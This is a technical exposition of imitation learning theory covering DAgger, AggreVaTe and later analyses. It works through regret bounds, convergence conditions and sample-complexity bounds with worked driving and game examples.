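Each term on the left of the second line is a policy's loss on the states it visits. At least one of the N terms is no larger than their average, so at least one policy has a loss of at most ε_N + γ_N on the states it visits. The recovery bound μHε requires this kind of error.

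The argument replaces a hard problem with a series of easier ones. Searching directly for a policy with low loss on its own states is difficult because changing the policy also changes the states, and the objective is generally not convex even when ℓ is. Within one round of DAgger, the states stay fixed while the learner trains, so the task is ordinary supervised learning. However, the learner must choose π̂_i before the states used to evaluate it in round i are known, like a player whose opponent moves second. The environment is not adversarial, but a regret bound that holds against every such opponent also holds for the states the environment produces.

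DAgger keeps fitting states that earlier and worse policies visited. Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), in *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, explain that each new batch is a smaller fraction of the whole dataset than the last, so training should eventually stabilise. If consecutive policies are similar, the old states are a good guide to the new ones.

The theorem guarantees that at least one policy in the sequence is good, but not necessarily the last. The learner can look for a good one by running each policy and measuring its loss on the states it reaches. Ross and colleagues add that picking one of the N policies at random and using it for the whole episode gives the same guarantee on average over the draw. The last policy is a less safe choice. In *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, Cheng (2018) finds that in a general framework built on the same idea of aggregating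 data, the policies need not converge or keep improving unless the problem meets a stability condition.

### Letting the expert make some of the decisions

If β_i is above zero, the data for round i come from the mixed policy π_i, but the learner wants a guarantee for π̂_i on its own. The two behave identically in any episode in which the expert never takes over. This has probability (1 − β_i)^H, which is at least 1 − Hβ_i. The sum of the absolute differences between their state distributions is therefore at most 2Hβ_i. If ℓ_max is the largest possible loss in a state, the loss of π̂_i on its own states exceeds its loss on the mixed policy's states by at most

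2ℓ_max · min(1, Hβ_i)

Now average this over the rounds. Suppose β_i never increases, and let n_β be the number of the N rounds in which it is above 1/H. In those rounds the proof uses the 1, and in the rest it uses Hβ_i. The main theorem follows: for some policy π̂ in the sequence,

loss of π̂ on its own states ≤ ε_N + γ_N + (2ℓ_max/N) · [ n_β + H Σ_(i>n_β) β_i ]

For H = 100 and ℓ_max = 1, the last term is 2/N if the expert is in control only in round 1. For large N, it is about 17/N for β_i = 0.5^(i−1) and 107/N for β_i = 0.9^(i−1). After 20 rounds, the first two schedules give 0.1 and 0.86. The third still gives 2, because its β_i stays above 1/H through round 44. That is twice the largest possible loss, so the bound is uninformative for this schedule until more than 100 rounds have passed. The bound also doesn't include any benefit from the better data that mixing may collect, since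 β_i appears only as a penalty.

If ℓ is at least as large as the 0-1 loss in every state, we can put the right-hand side into the recovery bound:

J(π^E) − J(π̂) ≤ μH · ( ε_N + γ_N + mixing penalty )

### How many rounds and how many trajectories

With a strongly convex loss, γ_N falls roughly like log N/N. Ignoring logarithms, γ_N and the mixing penalty are both of order 1/H after order H rounds, and the imitation gap is at most μHε_N plus a constant after order μH rounds. With constants of one and H = 100, log N/N falls below 1/100 after about 650 rounds, compared with 46,000 rounds for SMILe and nine million for SEARN. The added constant can still exceed μHε_N. If μ = 1 and ε_N = 0.001, then μHε_N is 0.1 points, and a constant of one point is ten times larger, although more rounds would reduce it.

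These counts assume that each round supplies an unlimited number of trajectories, so that the learner knows ℓ_i exactly. In practice it has m trajectories and sees only the average loss on them. For the j-th trajectory of round i, let Y_ij be the true expected loss of π̂_i under π_i minus its loss on that trajectory. The learner fixes π̂_i before collecting the data for round i, so Y_ij has mean zero whatever happened earlier. A sequence of bounded quantities with this property is a martingale difference sequence, and the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality limits how far its average can stray from zero. With probability at least 1 − δ,

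(1/mN) Σ_i Σ_j Y_ij ≤ ℓ_max · √( 2 log(1/δ) / (mN) )

The finite-sample theorem adds this term to the earlier bound and replaces ε_N with ε̂_N, the best policy's average loss on the sampled states. The sampling term has no log|Π| because the learner tests each policy on data it did not use to choose that policy. The size of the policy class affects the bound only through the regret and ε̂_N.

For the sampling term to be at most 1/H, mN must be of order H² log(1/δ). With H = 100, δ = 0.05 and ℓ_max = 1, that is about 60,000 trajectories and six million expert labels. If one wrong action can reduce the reward by μ, keeping the extra loss in reward constant requires on the order of μ²H² log(1/δ) trajectories.

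Ross and colleagues say that an analysis using strong convexity "may lead" to a tighter bound, which would reduce the requirement to order H log(H/δ) trajectories, or about 760 for the same numbers and a constant of one. They base this on Kakade and Tewari's *On the Generalization Ability of Online Strongly Convex Programming Algorithms*, which looks at how much worse the learner's current choice does than the best choice on the same random example. With a strongly convex loss, the variance of that difference shrinks as the learner approaches the best choice, so the sampling error shrinks too. The proof assumes that the expected loss is the same function in every round, but in DAgger it changes whenever the policy changes, so the result does not carry over directly.

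### What the guarantee assumes

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that DAgger needs a strongly convex loss or some other way to achieve low regret, whereas SEARN and their own earlier algorithms needed only classification. The 0-1 loss does not meet this requirement. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, construct a decision process for which every learner that picks its policies from a certain deterministic class has regret proportional to N, even if it picks at random. The usual remedy is to minimise a convex substitute such as the squared loss, but Li and Zhang point out that this can produce a very different policy from minimising the 0-1 loss when the expert is outside the class.

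A regularizer can supply the missing curvature, but a weak regularizer gives a loose bound. Kakade and Tewari quote a regret bound of L²(1 + ln N)/(2ν) over N rounds for losses with slope at most L and curvature at least ν. If L = 1 and ν = 0.0001, the bound on the average regret after 20 rounds is about 1,000, which guarantees nothing. For neural networks the loss is not convex in the weights, so low regret is an assumption about how training behaves.

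The policy class must also contain a policy with a small ε_N, which measures disagreement with the expert on the states that the whole sequence of learners visited, rather than on the expert's states as the cloning error ε does. On the kerbed road with H = 100, let gusts push a car from the centre to the edge one time in a hundred. If the learner's camera can't distinguish the edge from the centre, the only deterministic policies are to hold always and to turn always. The careful driver spends about one step in 100 at the edge, so always holding has a cloning error of 0.01. But under that policy the first gust leaves the car at the edge for good, and it spends 37% of its steps there on average. DAgger adds those states to the training data but still returns the same policy as cloning, because always turning would be wrong on the other 63%. This policy has ε = 0.01 but ε_N = 0.37, and it earns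 about 36 points less than the expert.

Li and Zhang keep the two errors separate when comparing the methods. For cloning, they multiply H² by the class's lowest error on the expert's states. For interactive learning, they multiply μH by the class's lowest error on the worst mixture of states that N learners could produce. Both errors are zero if the problem is realizable. Otherwise the second can be much larger, and no one can measure ε_N before running the algorithm, because it depends on which policies the algorithm tries. Ross and colleagues handle this by assuming that for any distribution of states, some policy in Π has a loss of at most ε. The camera example violates that assumption for any small ε.

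Irreversible mistakes also make the required error very small. On the road with the ditch, where μ = 98, guaranteeing a loss of at most one point in 100 steps requires an error below about one in 10,000 on the learner's own states.

*Physical AI* describes DAgger's bounds as depending on no-regret and reduction assumptions and on the loss achievable at visited states. It goes a little too far in saying that they are not a guarantee for finite data, since the Azuma-Hoeffding version does cover finite data. But that version bounds the policy's loss in terms of a training loss and a regret that the learner must still achieve, so an engineer cannot use it to work out in advance how many demonstrations will be enough.

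Finally, DAgger needs an expert to label the states that the learner visits. A planning program can label millions of them, but a human driver must say how to steer a car that is following someone else's commands. Mixing the policy's actions with the expert's can make this harder. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching between the two makes the system oscillate, and experts then struggle to give corrections. One variant, HG-DAgger, makes the task easier by letting the expert decide when to take over and when to give back control. But long stretches of expert driving can take the system far from the states that the policy would reach by itself, which are the ones the reduction needs data from. Another variant, ThriftyDAgger, saves labels by asking for help only in states that look unfamiliar or risky, but it relies on good estimates of novelty and risk. DAgger must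 also let the learner make mistakes while it collects data. Ross and colleagues ran all their experiments on computers, but in a real car those mistakes may be dangerous.

### Racing, Super Mario and handwriting

The first experiment again used Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. If the kart falls off, the game puts it back in the centre of the track. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and the learner updated the steering five times a second. Ross and colleagues used regularized least squares to fit the learner, a linear function of the pixel colours in a 25-by-19 version of the game image. A human expert labelled each image with the correct joystick position. DAgger and SMILe each ran for 20 iterations, with one training lap (about 1,000 labelled images) per iteration. In DAgger, the expert drove only the first lap.

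Plain cloning did not improve as the expert drove more laps. SMILe's policy still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 iterations, partly because its random switching sometimes produced bad actions. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after five iterations and never did after 15.

DAgger learned the racing game far faster than the theory predicts. If we treat a lap as an episode of H = 1,000 decisions, the Azuma-Hoeffding bound requires about six million laps before the sampling term falls to 1/H. In *Explaining Fast Improvement in Online Imitation Learning*, Yan, Boots and Cheng (2020) study this kind of mismatch and cite an off-road driving system that learned to copy a planning controller in three rounds of DAgger. They prove that for convex, smooth and non-negative losses, the learner's average loss approaches the best achievable at a rate of about 1/N + √(ξ/N), where N is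 the number of rounds and ξ is the loss of the best policy in the class. If the class can nearly match the expert, ξ is close to zero and the fast 1/N term dominates, even without strong convexity. This may explain part of the speed in the racing game, though Ross and colleagues don't report ξ for it.

For Super Mario Bros., the expert was again a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The learner's input was 27,152 binary features describing Mario's condition, his recent actions and the area around him in the last four images. Four linear classifiers determined whether to press left, right, jump and speed. Each of the 20 iterations added 5,000 labelled states. Ross and colleagues measured the average distance Mario travelled in randomly generated stages, which were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long and had a 60-second limit.

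When the expert played only in the first iteration, DAgger reached an average of 2,980 units, or about 70% of a stage. The best result, 3,030, came from β_i = 0.5^(i−1). With β_i = 0.9^(i−1), learning was much slower, and performance was still improving when the experiment ended. DAgger outperformed SMILe, and it outperformed SEARN at all ten settings of SEARN's mixing parameter that Ross and colleagues tried. They tentatively suggest that DAgger gained the extra 50 units because the early policies often got Mario stuck and filled the dataset with near-copies of one situation, whereas an expert who sometimes took over freed him and let him collect more varied data. The 35 useless ditch labels in the driving example have the same cause. But 50 units is an improvement of less than 2%, and 0.5 was the best of nine values of p, so the advantage could be due to chance.

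Plain cloning stagnated in this game too. The clone often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations never showed Mario right next to an obstacle, and adding more would not have changed that. Similarly, the expert's laps in the racing game were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovery.

This explains why the clones could not recover, but not why they kept making mistakes. A clone that copied the expert perfectly in the expert's own states would never touch the obstacle, and more demonstrations should bring a learner closer to perfect copying if its policy class contains the expert. The plateau suggests that these classes did not contain the expert. A linear function of pixel colours is unlikely to reproduce a person's steering exactly, and four linear classifiers are unlikely to reproduce a planner that simulates the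 future. In that case, the cloning error levels off above zero and the clone keeps straying into states from which the demonstrations contain no examples of recovery.

The handwriting experiment treated word recognition as imitation, with the correct letters as the expert's actions. The dataset had about 6,600 words and 52,000 characters in ten parts. Ross and colleagues trained on nine parts and tested on the tenth, repeating this until each part had been the test set. A linear classifier predicted the letters of each word from left to right, using the image of the current letter and its own prediction for the previous one.

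| Method | Characters correct |
|---|---|
| Each letter classified independently | 82% |
| Cloning, with the previous letter always correct in training | 83.6% |
| DAgger | 85.5% |

Cloning improved on independent classification even though the classifier had never seen a wrong previous letter in training. DAgger trained the classifier on inputs that included its own guesses for the previous letter, and accuracy rose a further 1.9 points. SEARN did about as well as DAgger when each new classifier took over all or most of the decisions, although the same setting had been unstable in Mario. Ross and colleagues attribute the difference to how little of the input depends on earlier predictions. A wrong guess changes only the features that encode the previous letter, so the classifier can still use the image of the current letter to identify it.

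## Learning from the expert's cost-to-go, and the limits of the no-regret guarantee, 2014–2022

DAgger's training loss counts disagreements with the expert, giving a harmless disagreement the same weight as one that causes a crash. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates the problem with a road beside a cliff. A learner that drives off the cliff can easily match the expert from then on, because the expert's label is always "straight ahead".

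The driving task can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the horizon is 100 on the road with the ditch, and gusts push the car from the centre to the edge one time in 20. The learner's camera shows the same image in all three states, so the only deterministic policies are to always hold and to always turn. Suppose also that the careful driver's label in the ditch is "hold".

| Policy | Disagreements per episode | Points lost through wrong actions | Reward |
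|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold | 1 | 75 | 20 |
| Always turn | 50 | 45 | 50 |

The policy of always holding puts the car in the ditch after about 20 steps, and from then on all its actions match the expert's. DAgger starts from the expert's states, where holding is nearly always right, so it chooses this policy and never switches, even though always turning would score 30 points more.

The third column weights each wrong action by the points lost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A turn in the centre loses about 0.9 points. Holding at the edge loses everything the expert would still have earned, up to 93 points. On this measure, always turning is the better policy.

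### AggreVaTe

Ross and Bagnell's 2014 algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), trains on this measure:

1. In round i, form a mixed policy π_i as in DAgger. By default the expert drives in round 1 and the learner in all later rounds.
2. Pick a step h at random and run π_i for h − 1 steps.
3. In the state s_h that it reaches, try some action a, for example one chosen at random.
4. Let the expert drive from step h + 1 to the end, and record the total reward from step h onwards.
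5. Repeat this for m episodes and add the m records to the dataset.
6. Train the next policy on the whole dataset to choose actions with high recorded reward.
7. After N rounds, return whichever policy does best in validation.

Each record is a noisy measurement of Q_h(s, a), the quantity that defined the recovery cost. Ross and Bagnell record costs rather than rewards, hence the name cost-to-go. Step 6 can fit a function of state, step and action to the records by least squares, and the policy then takes the action with the highest prediction. SEARN collects similar data but lets its current policy finish the episode. In practice, its users usually let the expert finish as a short cut, which Ross and Bagnell's analysis justifies.

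The guarantee needs a measure of how well the policy class can do on the new loss. Let E_i average over the random step and the states that π_i visits, and define

ε_class = min over π in Π of (1/N) Σ_i E_i [ max_a Q_h(s, a) − Q_h(s, π(s)) ]

If ε_regret is the average regret and Q_max the largest possible cost-to-go, the best policy in the sequence satisfies

J(π^E) − J(π̂) ≤ H(ε_class + ε_regret) + 2HQ_max/N

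when the expert drives only in round 1. The proof follows the one for the recovery bound, but μ drops out because AggreVaTe's loss already measures what each wrong action costs. With the uninformative camera, Hε_class settles at about 45 points, which is exactly what always turning loses relative to the expert.

This precision is expensive. An episode of DAgger yields H labels, but an episode of AggreVaTe yields one record. Ross and Bagnell also prove a finite-sample version for random exploration with regression, in which the sampling error enters the bound as

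2√|A| · H · (log(1/δ)/(Nm))^(1/4)

up to a constant, where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions, H = 100, δ = 0.05 and a constant of one, this term falls to one point after about 19 billion episodes. Ross and Bagnell attribute part of the slowness to the conversion from regression error to decision error, which other training methods avoid. They suggest starting with DAgger and using AggreVaTe only to refine the result.

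### Doing better than the expert, and failing to

A learner that knows the expert's cost-to-go can detect the expert's mistakes. The weaver, for example, turns both in the centre and at the edge, and earns 5 points out of 10. With ten steps left in the centre, turning and then letting the weaver drive gives 5 points, but holding first gives 6. With nine steps left, the two actions tie. On average, holding is better in the centre, while turning is better at the edge because it avoids the ditch. A stationary policy that AggreVaTe trains on the weaver therefore earns all 10 points, while a perfect clone earns 5.

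Choosing the best action assuming that some policy takes over afterwards is one step of policy iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Cheng measures ε_class against the expert's own action instead of the best one, which shows the possible gain because the term can then be negative, as it is for the weaver, where Hε_class is −5.

But one step of improvement may not reach the optimum, and a restricted policy class can make that step misleading. Ross and Bagnell imagine two routes to a goal, a short one along a narrow road between cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert takes the narrow road without trouble, but no policy in the class can stay on it. AggreVaTe still steers towards the narrow road, because it learns from costs measured while the expert drives the rest of the way. The learned policy goes over the cliff, although the class contains policies that could have taken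 the safe route.

Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, prove that a learner trained only on the expert's cost-to-go can miss arbitrarily large improvements when the expert is poor. In their example, one of two first actions is slightly worse if the expert finishes the task but far better if the learned policy does. The learner sees only the first case, so it never finds the better action. Their algorithm, LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), chooses at random before each trial whether the expert or the current learner will finish. Its guarantee bounds a weighted sum of the gap to the expert and the gain still available from changing single decisions. So the learned policy either comes close to the expert and has little to gain from such changes, or already beats the expert by a wide margin.

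They tested this on parsing, where a program links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In all the runs below, the learner made the early decisions, but the runs differ in which policy made the remaining ones. The figures are percentages of words linked correctly.

| Expert | Expert finishes | Coin toss | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Right only in obvious cases | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
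| Arbitrary | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

The coin toss barely lowers performance when the expert is good and raises it by 13.6 points when the expert is useless. But Chang and colleagues construct a problem in which any algorithm that changes one decision at a time needs on the order of 2^H updates to reach a policy that no single change can improve.

### Reinforcement learning and neural networks

Ross and Bagnell turn AggreVaTe into a reinforcement learning method by swapping the two drivers. Their NRPI (No-Regret Policy Iteration) draws a starting state for step h from a fixed exploration distribution ν_h, tries an action, and lets the current learner finish. The states can come from an expert's demonstrations or from prior knowledge of the task. For every policy π' in the class,

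J(π') − J(π̂) ≤ Hε_regret + HQ_max D(ν, π')

where D is the summed absolute difference between ν_h and the state distribution of π', averaged over steps. If ν matches the states of the best policy in the class, NRPI finds a policy equally good in the limit. But Q_max can be as large as H, so with H = 100 the bound says nothing unless D is below 0.01. Ross and Bagnell know of no method that is guaranteed to move ν towards the right states during training. A later reduction, by Cheng, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *A Reduction from Reinforcement Learning to No-Regret Online Learning*, does target the optimal policy, but it assumes a simulator that can sample the outcome of any action in any state.

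For neural networks, retraining on all past data in every round becomes slow. Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, take a single gradient step per round and discard the data. The gradient raises the probability of actions with a low expert cost-to-go, in states the learner has just visited:

∇ℓ = (1/H) Σ_h E_s [ Σ_a ∇π(a | s) · C_h(s, a) ]

Here C_h is the cost-to-go, and the update moves against the gradient. If the loss is convex in the policy, average regret falls like 1/√N. The guarantee does not cover the experiments because they use neural networks, which do not meet this condition.

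In those experiments the learner beat its expert by 25% at balancing a pole on a cart, by 5.8% at swinging up a two-link arm and by 5.4% at simulated walking. On a hopping robot it reached 97% of the expert's reward. Sun and colleagues reported the best policy found so far, averaged over five or ten runs. Picking the best of many noisy evaluations inflates a score, so the two smaller gains are weaker evidence than the 25% gain.

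They also show how informative a cost-to-go can be. In a binary tree with S states and a reward only at the leaves, comparing the exact costs-to-go of the two actions at the root rules out half the leaves. AggreVaTe's total loss over N episodes is then of order log S, whereas any reinforcement learner's is at least of order √(SN).

### When the last policy is good

The guarantees for DAgger and AggreVaTe cover the best policy in the sequence, but practitioners often keep the last one. Cheng uses a two-step problem to show that the last policy can perform very badly. The state starts at 0, the first action x moves it to θx, and the penalty is the squared difference between the second action and the new state. The expert always chooses the action equal to the current state. The learner must choose the same action x at both steps, so x = 0 is optimal.

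In round n the learner plays x_n, reaches the state θx_n, and sees the expert play θx_n there. The loss for the round is therefore (θx_n − x)², and Follow-the-Leader picks the average of the labels so far:

x_(n+1) = θ · (x_1 + … + x_n)/n

With θ = 10 and x_1 = 1, the sequence begins 1, 10, 55, 220. The policy's cost is 81x², so it rises from 81 to nearly four million in three rounds. The regret theorem still holds, because no single number fits all these labels and the best fixed policy in hindsight also has a high cost. With θ = 0.5, the sequence begins 1, 0.5, 0.375, 0.3125 and converges to zero.

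In general, θ is a ratio. Its numerator measures how sharply the slope of the loss changes when the policy that generates the states changes, and its denominator α is the curvature of the loss. If G bounds the slope, Cheng proves that the last policy's loss on its own states is at most

ε̃ + (θe^(1−θ)G)²/(2α) · N^(2(θ−1))

The policies converge if θ is below 1, and the two-step problem shows that they can diverge if it is above 1. Convergence becomes very slow as θ approaches 1 from below. At θ = 0.5 the second term falls like 1/N, but at θ = 0.9 a tenfold reduction takes 100,000 times as many rounds. ε̃ is easier to keep small than ε_class, because the class only has to contain a good response for each policy's states taken separately. A fixed number of samples per round leaves a constant error, but choosing the best policy by validation also leaves an error of the same order.

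Cheng examines two ways to stabilise an unstable problem. The first lets the expert make each decision with a fixed probability q, which works if q exceeds (1 − 1/θ)^(1/H). For θ = 2 and H = 100, the expert must make more than 99.3% of the decisions, and the accompanying bound is then too loose to be useful. The second adds a penalty, with weight λ above θ − 1, for disagreeing with the expert on the expert's own states. In the two-step problem with θ = 10, a weight of λ = 10 multiplies each average by 10/11 instead of 10, so the sequence shrinks. The penalty increases the class error by a factor of at most 1 + λ. In practice, adding it amounts to keeping the original demonstrations in the training set with enough weight.

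### Mixing policies at every step

All of this assumes a loss with curvature, which the 0-1 loss lacks. Li and Zhang use an example with only three states to prove that a proper learner, which always plays a policy from the class, can have regret on the 0-1 loss that grows in proportion to N.

At a fork, the driver goes left or right and stays on that branch for the rest of the episode. The expert goes left at the fork, steers right on the left branch and steers left on the right branch. The driver loses a point for each wrong choice on a branch. The class contains two policies, "always left" and "always right". Either policy disagrees with the expert on at least H − 1 of the H steps when the learner plays it. In any given state, exactly one of the two disagrees with the expert, so in hindsight one of them has an average loss of at most 1/2 on the states visited over all the rounds. For H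 = 100, the average regret is therefore at least 0.49, however many rounds the learner plays.

An improper learner may play policies outside the class. Li and Zhang let it draw a policy at random at every step, with probabilities u. The loss in each round is then linear in u, and standard algorithms achieve regret of order √(N log|Π|). On the fork, tossing a fair coin at each step reduces the cost from 99 points to 49.5, and the average regret is only 0.005.

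Tossing the coin once per episode would not help, because each policy still loses 99 points on its own branch. An analysis that averages both policies' losses over both branches again gives 49.5, because it includes the good steering of "always left" on the right branch, which that policy never reaches. Li and Zhang point out that one of Sun and colleagues' theorems has this flaw. DAgger can safely draw its final policy once per episode because it measures each policy's loss on the states that policy itself reaches.

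A large class has too many policies for the learner to store a weight for each. Li and Zhang call an ordinary classification program several times, each time adding randomly perturbed examples to the data, and mix the resulting policies. Their 2022 proof requires a small set of states such that any two policies in the class differ on at least one of them, and such sets are known for only a few classes. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2023) replaces this requirement with access to samples from a distribution that covers every state the learner might visit. For an estimation error of ε points, the upper bound for both methods is on the order of μ²H²/ε² expert labels, and the corresponding bound for cloning is H⁴/ε². With μ = 1 and H = 100, the bound for cloning is 10,000 times larger, but cloning may need far fewer labels than its upper bound suggests.

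Their practical variant, Bootstrap-DAgger, does not need the covering distribution. It trains five networks on random resamples of the data and lets them control the robot jointly. On four simulated robots it outperformed DAgger in all but one setting, where the two performed equally well, but it took about twice as long to run. A single network trained on the data the five had collected did just as well, so the gain came from the states they visited and not from averaging their outputs.

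Dynamic regret compares the learner in each round with the best policy for that round's states, instead of with one fixed policy for all rounds. Keeping it low would give a stronger guarantee, with a smaller error in place of the class error, much as ε̃ replaces ε_class in Cheng's bound. Li and Zhang (2022) prove that when the loss measures how much worse each action is than the expert's, as AggreVaTe's does, keeping dynamic regret low is at least as hard as computing an approximate Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game. In such an equilibrium, neither player can gain much by changing strategy alone. Most computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm exists for computing one. The achievable guarantee therefore still depends on which states a particular run happens to visit, and it does not ensure that the learner finds the best policy in the class. Li and Zhang leave both as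 open problems.

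## How many demonstrations small decision problems require, 2020–2022

The bounds of 2010 to 2014 limit how much reward a policy with error rate ε can lose. They don't give the error rate a learner will have after a given number of demonstrations, or show whether a different algorithm would do better with the same data. In 2020 Rajaraman and colleagues asked how small any algorithm could make the imitation gap after n trajectories.

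Statisticians answer this kind of question with minimax bounds. Fix the horizon H, the number of states |S| and the number of demonstrations n. For each learning algorithm, find the decision problem and expert that give it the largest expected gap. The minimax gap is the best worst case that any algorithm can achieve:

min over algorithms, max over problems and experts, of J(π^E) − E[J(π̂)]

The expectation is an average over the random demonstrations. Proving an upper bound requires only one algorithm that does well on every problem. A lower bound is harder to prove because it must hold for every algorithm.

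Rajaraman and colleagues study tabular problems, which have few enough states for the learner to store a separate action for each state at each step. Because these actions need not be related, seeing the expert act in one state at step 3 gives no information about how it acts in other states, or in the same state at step 4. The reward at each step again lies between 0 and 1.

### States missing from the demonstrations

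If the expert is deterministic, a clone can copy its action wherever the demonstrations include that state at that step. It can go wrong only in states that are missing from the data. Suppose the expert is in some state at step h with probability p. All n demonstrations miss that state with probability (1 − p)^n, so it adds at most

p(1 − p)^n

to the clone's expected error at step h. A common state is almost certain to be in the data, and a very rare one hardly matters. The worst value of p is 1/(n + 1), and even then the product is at most 4/(9n). For example, a state with p = 0.01 adds at most 0.009 after 10 demonstrations, 0.0037 after 100, and less than one in a million after 1,000.

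Adding up the states gives an expected error of at most 4|S|/(9n). Substituting this for ε in Ross and Bagnell's bound H²ε gives

J(π^E) − E[J(π̂)] ≤ (4/9) · |S|H²/n

The bound does not depend on the number of actions, because the proof already assumes that the clone chooses the wrong action in every state missing from the demonstrations. With three states and H = 100, the bound guarantees an average loss of at most one point after about 13,000 demonstrations. The counting argument required 51,000, although its guarantee held with 95% probability rather than on average. It also covered only eight stationary policies, whereas this bound allows the expert to follow a different rule at every step.

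### A problem that is hard for every learner

To show that no algorithm can improve on |S|H²/n by more than a constant factor, Rajaraman and colleagues construct a problem with one common state, |S| − 2 rare states and one bad state. Each rare state has probability 1/(n + 1). At every step, each state except the bad one has one correct action, which earns one point and leads to a state drawn afresh from the same probabilities. Any other action earns nothing and sends the learner to the bad state, where it stays without reward until the episode ends. The expert always chooses correctly and earns H points.

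The proof picks the correct actions at random, so a learner can only guess in a state that is missing from the data, and with two actions it is wrong half the time. If every algorithm has a large gap on average over these random problems, then each algorithm must have a large gap on at least one of them.

With 12 states, 1,000 demonstrations and H = 100, the learner has a probability of about 0.0037 at each step of meeting a rare state that the data do not cover, so its chance of a wrong action is about 0.0018. After its first wrong action, it loses the reward for the rest of the episode, and its expected loss is 8.7 points. The upper bound of 53 points is about six times as large, but both scale as |S|H²/n when that expression is well below H.

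The construction changes with n because the rare states have probability 1/(n + 1). It gives a loss of 0.9 points when rebuilt for 10,000 demonstrations. But if the learner gets 10,000 demonstrations on the problem designed for 1,000, nearly every rare state appears in the data and the loss falls to about a thousandth of a point. The minimax rate therefore describes the hardest problem for each amount of data. On any one tabular problem with a deterministic expert, cloning eventually improves much faster than 1/n.

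The lower bound also applies to learners that can query the expert. Suppose a learner has no demonstrations but can run n episodes and ask for the expert's action in every state it visits. If it departs from the expert's action, it moves to the bad state and learns nothing more about the other states in that episode. It therefore learns most by following the expert's answer at every step, which produces an ordinary demonstration. So n episodes of querying provide no more information than n demonstrations, and in the worst case DAgger cannot improve on cloning by more than a constant factor.

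Ross and Bagnell's 2010 example cannot establish a lower bound that holds for every learner, because behaviour cloning has a gap of zero on it after a single trajectory.

### Copying the frequencies of a stochastic expert

With a stochastic expert, a clone can be wrong even in states it has seen, because a few recorded actions give only a rough estimate of the expert's probabilities. Even with one state, the estimate's error in total variation distance shrinks no faster than √(|A|/n), where |A| is the number of available actions. Multiplying this error by H² gives a much weaker guarantee than the one for deterministic experts.

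Rajaraman and colleagues show that this reasoning is too pessimistic about the average reward. Their algorithm, MIMIC-EMP, copies the expert's observed action frequencies in every recorded state and picks actions uniformly at random elsewhere. Its expected gap is at most of order

|S|H² log(n) / n

This matches the lower bound except for the logarithm, and it doesn't depend on the number of actions.

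The proof imagines that, for each state and step, the expert has written out an endless list of random actions in advance. Whenever a demonstration reaches that state at that step, the expert takes the next action on the list. Now compare two policies:

- The first plays the opening entry of the list wherever the demonstrations reveal it, and a random action elsewhere. Averaged over datasets, it earns the same as MIMIC-EMP, because the opening entry is as good a sample of the expert's behaviour as any other recorded action.
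- The second plays the opening entry everywhere, including in states that the demonstrations missed. No real learner could do this, but its average reward equals the expert's, because every entry is a draw from the expert's own probabilities.

The two policies behave identically until they reach a state missing from the data. This happens in an episode with probability at most |S|H log(n)/n, and the loss is then at most H.

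The guarantee holds on average over datasets. Suppose there is one decision, the expert tosses a fair coin between left and right, and only left earns a point. After 100 demonstrations, the clone might go left 45% or 55% of the time, so its reward is typically off by about 0.05. These errors cancel on average, so the expected gap is exactly zero, but the error on a single dataset typically shrinks like 1/√n. For a deterministic expert, there is no such difference between the average and a single dataset, and Rajaraman and colleagues also prove a bound of order 1/n that holds with high probability.

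### What a learner gains from knowing the dynamics

A learner that knows the transition probabilities can work out where each action leads, which gives it a basis for choosing an action in an unseen state that a clone lacks. Suppose that none of 20 demonstrations on the gusty road includes the edge. The learner should turn there, because it can calculate that turning leads back to the centre, where the expert spends nearly all its time, while holding leads to the ditch, where the expert never goes.

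Maximum likelihood makes no use of this knowledge, so it cannot choose between clones that differ only in unseen states.

One alternative, a form of moment matching, is to choose the policy whose frequencies of states and actions are closest to those in the demonstrations. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues prove in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) that this policy's expected gap is at most of order H√(|S|/n). This bound is linear in the horizon but shrinks slowly with n, because the learner also matches random variation in the demonstrations.

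Their lower bound uses a problem with two states and two actions. The expert's first action leads to either state with equal probability, and the state then never changes. One state earns a point per step and the other earns nothing, so with H = 100 the expert earns about 50 points. Suppose 55 of 100 demonstrations happen to end up in the state that earns nothing. The learner will sometimes take the other action, which makes this state more likely, to reproduce the 55%. This loses about 5 points, even though the demonstrations show the correct action and behaviour cloning would copy it.

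MIMIC-MD, which Rajaraman and colleagues introduced in 2020 for deterministic experts, combines cloning with matching:

1. Split the demonstrations at random into two halves.
2. Copy the expert's action in every state and step that the first half contains.
3. Use the second half to estimate how often the expert is in each state, and takes each action, after passing through a state that the first half lacks.
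4. Choose actions in the missing states so that the learner's own frequencies, calculated from the known dynamics, come as close as possible to these estimates.

The expected gap is at most of order

min{ H√(|S|/n), |S|H^(3/2)/n }

A rough calculation explains both terms. Estimating |S| probabilities that add up to P from n samples leaves a total error of about √(|S|P/n). Ordinary matching estimates a complete distribution, so P = 1. Over H steps, the error is H√(|S|/n). MIMIC-MD estimates only the part of the distribution that comes after a missing state, where P is at most about |S|H/n. The error is therefore |S|√H/n per step and |S|H^(3/2)/n in total.

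The table compares the bounds for |S| = 10 and H = 100, with all constants set to one and losses capped at 100 points.

| Demonstrations | Cloning | Frequency matching | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 32 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

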